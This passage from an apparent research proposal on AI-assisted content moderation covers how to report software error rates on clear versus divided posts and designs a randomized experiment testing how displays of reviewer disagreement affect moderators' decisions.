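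A platform could report wrongful removals and missed violations separately for clear posts. For divided posts, it could report how often the software disagrees with a randomly chosen trained reviewer, and how often two such reviewers disagree with each other. If both figures are 45%, the software disagrees with reviewers as often as they disagree with each other.

A platform could misuse this method by calling its worst mistakes "divided" and leaving them out of the error rate. To guard against this, the platform should set the cutoff in advance, publish the share of posts on each side of it, and use different reviewers for sorting the posts and for scoring the software. The report should also keep the majority-based rate so that readers can compare it with earlier years.

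### A study with moderators

An experiment on split displays could randomly assign 320 working moderators to four groups of 80. Everyone would see the post, its thread and the relevant rule, and what the model adds would differ by group.

| Group | What the model adds |
|---|---|
| Verdict | "Remove" or "keep" |
| Confidence | The verdict and how confident the model is in it |
| Split | The verdict and the share of trained reviewers expected to remove the post |
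| Split with reasons | The same, plus the main reason on each side |

The confidence group is needed because any sign of doubt might make moderators more careful. If the split group does no better than the confidence group, the platform has no reason to prefer the split.

Each moderator would judge 40 clear posts and 40 divided ones, none of them live, so that the experiment affects no real authors. At least 50 other trained reviewers would have judged every post beforehand. The model's verdict should be wrong on ten of the clear posts, and on another ten it should be right but come with a false prediction of disagreement. The divided posts should include cases that depend on intent. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied 4.3 million entries in the moderation logs of 24 Reddit communities and found that moderators disputed one in seven cases, often ones involving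 trolling or coordinated raids.

**Effect of the displayed share.** For divided posts, the experimenters should vary the displayed share at random. If 65% of the earlier reviewers would remove a post, half of the split group would see 55% and the other half 75%, and both halves would see the verdict "remove". Any difference in their removal rates must then come from the number. With 80 moderators and 40 posts, this comparison would have 3,200 decisions, enough for about an 80% chance of detecting a five-point shift if the decisions were independent. Decisions by the same moderator are related, so a pilot should check whether the study needs more moderators. The experimenters should tell moderators at the start that some numbers are altered, and tell them afterwards which ones.

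On clear posts, the study's main measures are how often moderators accept a wrong verdict and how often they reject a right one. Divided posts have no correct answer to score, so the study should record how much the displayed number shifts moderators' decisions, how often they request a second opinion, and how often two moderators in the same group agree. More agreement isn't necessarily an improvement, because if everyone follows the displayed majority, agreement will be perfect even when the prediction is wrong. The study should also measure time and confidence, and compare early decisions with late ones, because tired moderators may rely on the number more.

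**Participants.** The study should include both paid reviewers and volunteers, who know their platform and its rules much better than crowd workers do. Bisharat and colleagues also recommend moderators with varied identities, because moderators may differ over severity in the same ways as annotators. For posts that target a group, some moderators should belong to it. A woman who sees that only 34% of the gaming forum's users object to the kitchen joke might give up a judgment that 70% of the forum's women share. The experimenters should therefore measure separately how much the reported split changes targeted moderators' judgments, and test whether the effect weakens when the display also gives the targeted group's own split.

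Half of the posts in the experiment are divided, far more than in an ordinary queue. At the rate Alipour and colleagues found, a moderator would have to judge about 280 cases to see 40 disputed ones, and may stop looking at the split long before then. A second stage should therefore test the most promising display for several weeks on a normal mix of posts, with moderators free to open the split only when they want it. A second reviewer who sees neither the split nor the first decision should then judge a random sample of the cases.
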